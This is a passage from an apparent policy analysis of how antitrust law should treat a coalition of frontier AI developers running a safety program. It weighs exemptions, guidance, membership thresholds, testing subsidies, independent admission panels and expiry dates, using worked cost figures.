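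Officials of both parties have been skeptical of an antitrust exemption. Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division under President Biden, said legitimate safety work doesn't need an exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

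Guidance has more support than an exemption. Most of the antitrust experts whose views the Chamber published in November opposed an exemption, and several wanted guidance or quick answers to companies that ask about a specific plan. One warned of a "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber didn't say how many experts took each side. In December 2024, the agencies withdrew the government's guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. They began work on a replacement in early 2026 but had not issued one by July.

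Felstead would go further for pauses, suggesting that Congress could amend the research act to allow temporary, reviewable limits on output that are tied to a particular danger. An amendment would help a coalition much more than guidance would, because guidance doesn't bind the courts that hear private lawsuits.

A market-share limit would help much less. One submission to the agencies recommended protecting research collaborations with less than 25% of the market, according to the same AI Central article. In March a White House official counted at least five frontier laboratories, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). A coalition that recruited all of them would far exceed any such limit and lose its protection.

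### Why a stronger benefit can do more harm

Suppose an exclusive benefit makes membership worth more than staying out, by 1% of a developer's revenue. Half of that difference is business that members gain, and half is business that outsiders lose. Membership still costs $10 million a year. The table shows what a developer gains by joining, and what happens if the coalition triples the benefit.

| Developer's revenue | Benefit of 1% | Benefit of 3% |
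|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | +$90 million | +$290 million |
| $400 million | −$6 million | +$2 million |
| $50 million | −$9.5 million | −$8.5 million |

If the largest developer thinks its freedom is worth $200 million a year, only the larger exclusive benefit will persuade it to join. That benefit also recruits the middle developer. But the smallest developer can't afford to join in either case, so the larger benefit hurts it by raising its lost business from $250,000 to $750,000 a year.

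A benefit that takes no business from outsiders, such as a fixed deadline for a government review, does less damage, but members with faster reviews can still beat an outsider to market.

### Ways to limit the damage

A size threshold helps small firms most directly, but it creates a sudden jump in costs. If the $10 million program becomes compulsory at $500 million in revenue, a developer that grows from $495 million to $505 million spends all its new revenue on compliance. Phasing in the requirements would fix that. The harder problem is that danger doesn't depend on revenue, since a company with few sales can publish a model that criminals find useful. A threshold based on capability would reflect the danger better, though some small developers would then need financial help.

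Subsidized testing could provide it. Giving 20 small developers $8 million each towards the program would cost $160 million a year, or 16 times CAISI's budget. If five large members funded this through a levy, each would pay $32 million a year, about 0.3% of $10 billion in revenue. The levy should be compulsory, because a testing body that depends on donations may hesitate to offend its donors.

Open membership on published criteria would stop members from turning away a rival just because it is a rival, but they could still write criteria that only they can meet. Criteria based on results are harder to rig than criteria based on how a developer is organized. A ten-person laboratory may have no use for an independent board committee, but it can show that outside testers failed to get help with a biological weapon from its model. An open-weight developer might fail that test because users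 can strip out its model's safeguards, but the coalition would then be excluding it for a real danger.

Members also shouldn't decide who meets the criteria, especially since some own stakes in other developers. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, and Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic. An independent panel could decide instead, but it would need technical experts, many of whom have worked for members. The panel could exclude anyone who owns shares in a member or recently worked for one, but that would leave fewer experts to choose from.

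Rejected applicants also need a fast appeal. Open-weight models are four months behind the leaders, so a six-month appeal would last longer than that gap. Until it decides, the panel could let the applicant use harmless benefits, such as eligibility for public contracts, but withhold working attacks and classified briefings.

Expiry dates would force members to justify their privileges again, but would make those privileges less attractive. At a discount rate of 15%, a benefit of $100 million a year is worth about $670 million if it lasts forever and $230 million if it ends after three years. If the constraint expires at the same time, a developer has at least as much reason to join for those three years. Before renewing the arrangement, the government could check how many developers had applied, how many the panel had rejected and why. A long period without new members would be a warning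 sign, as it was with the airlines.
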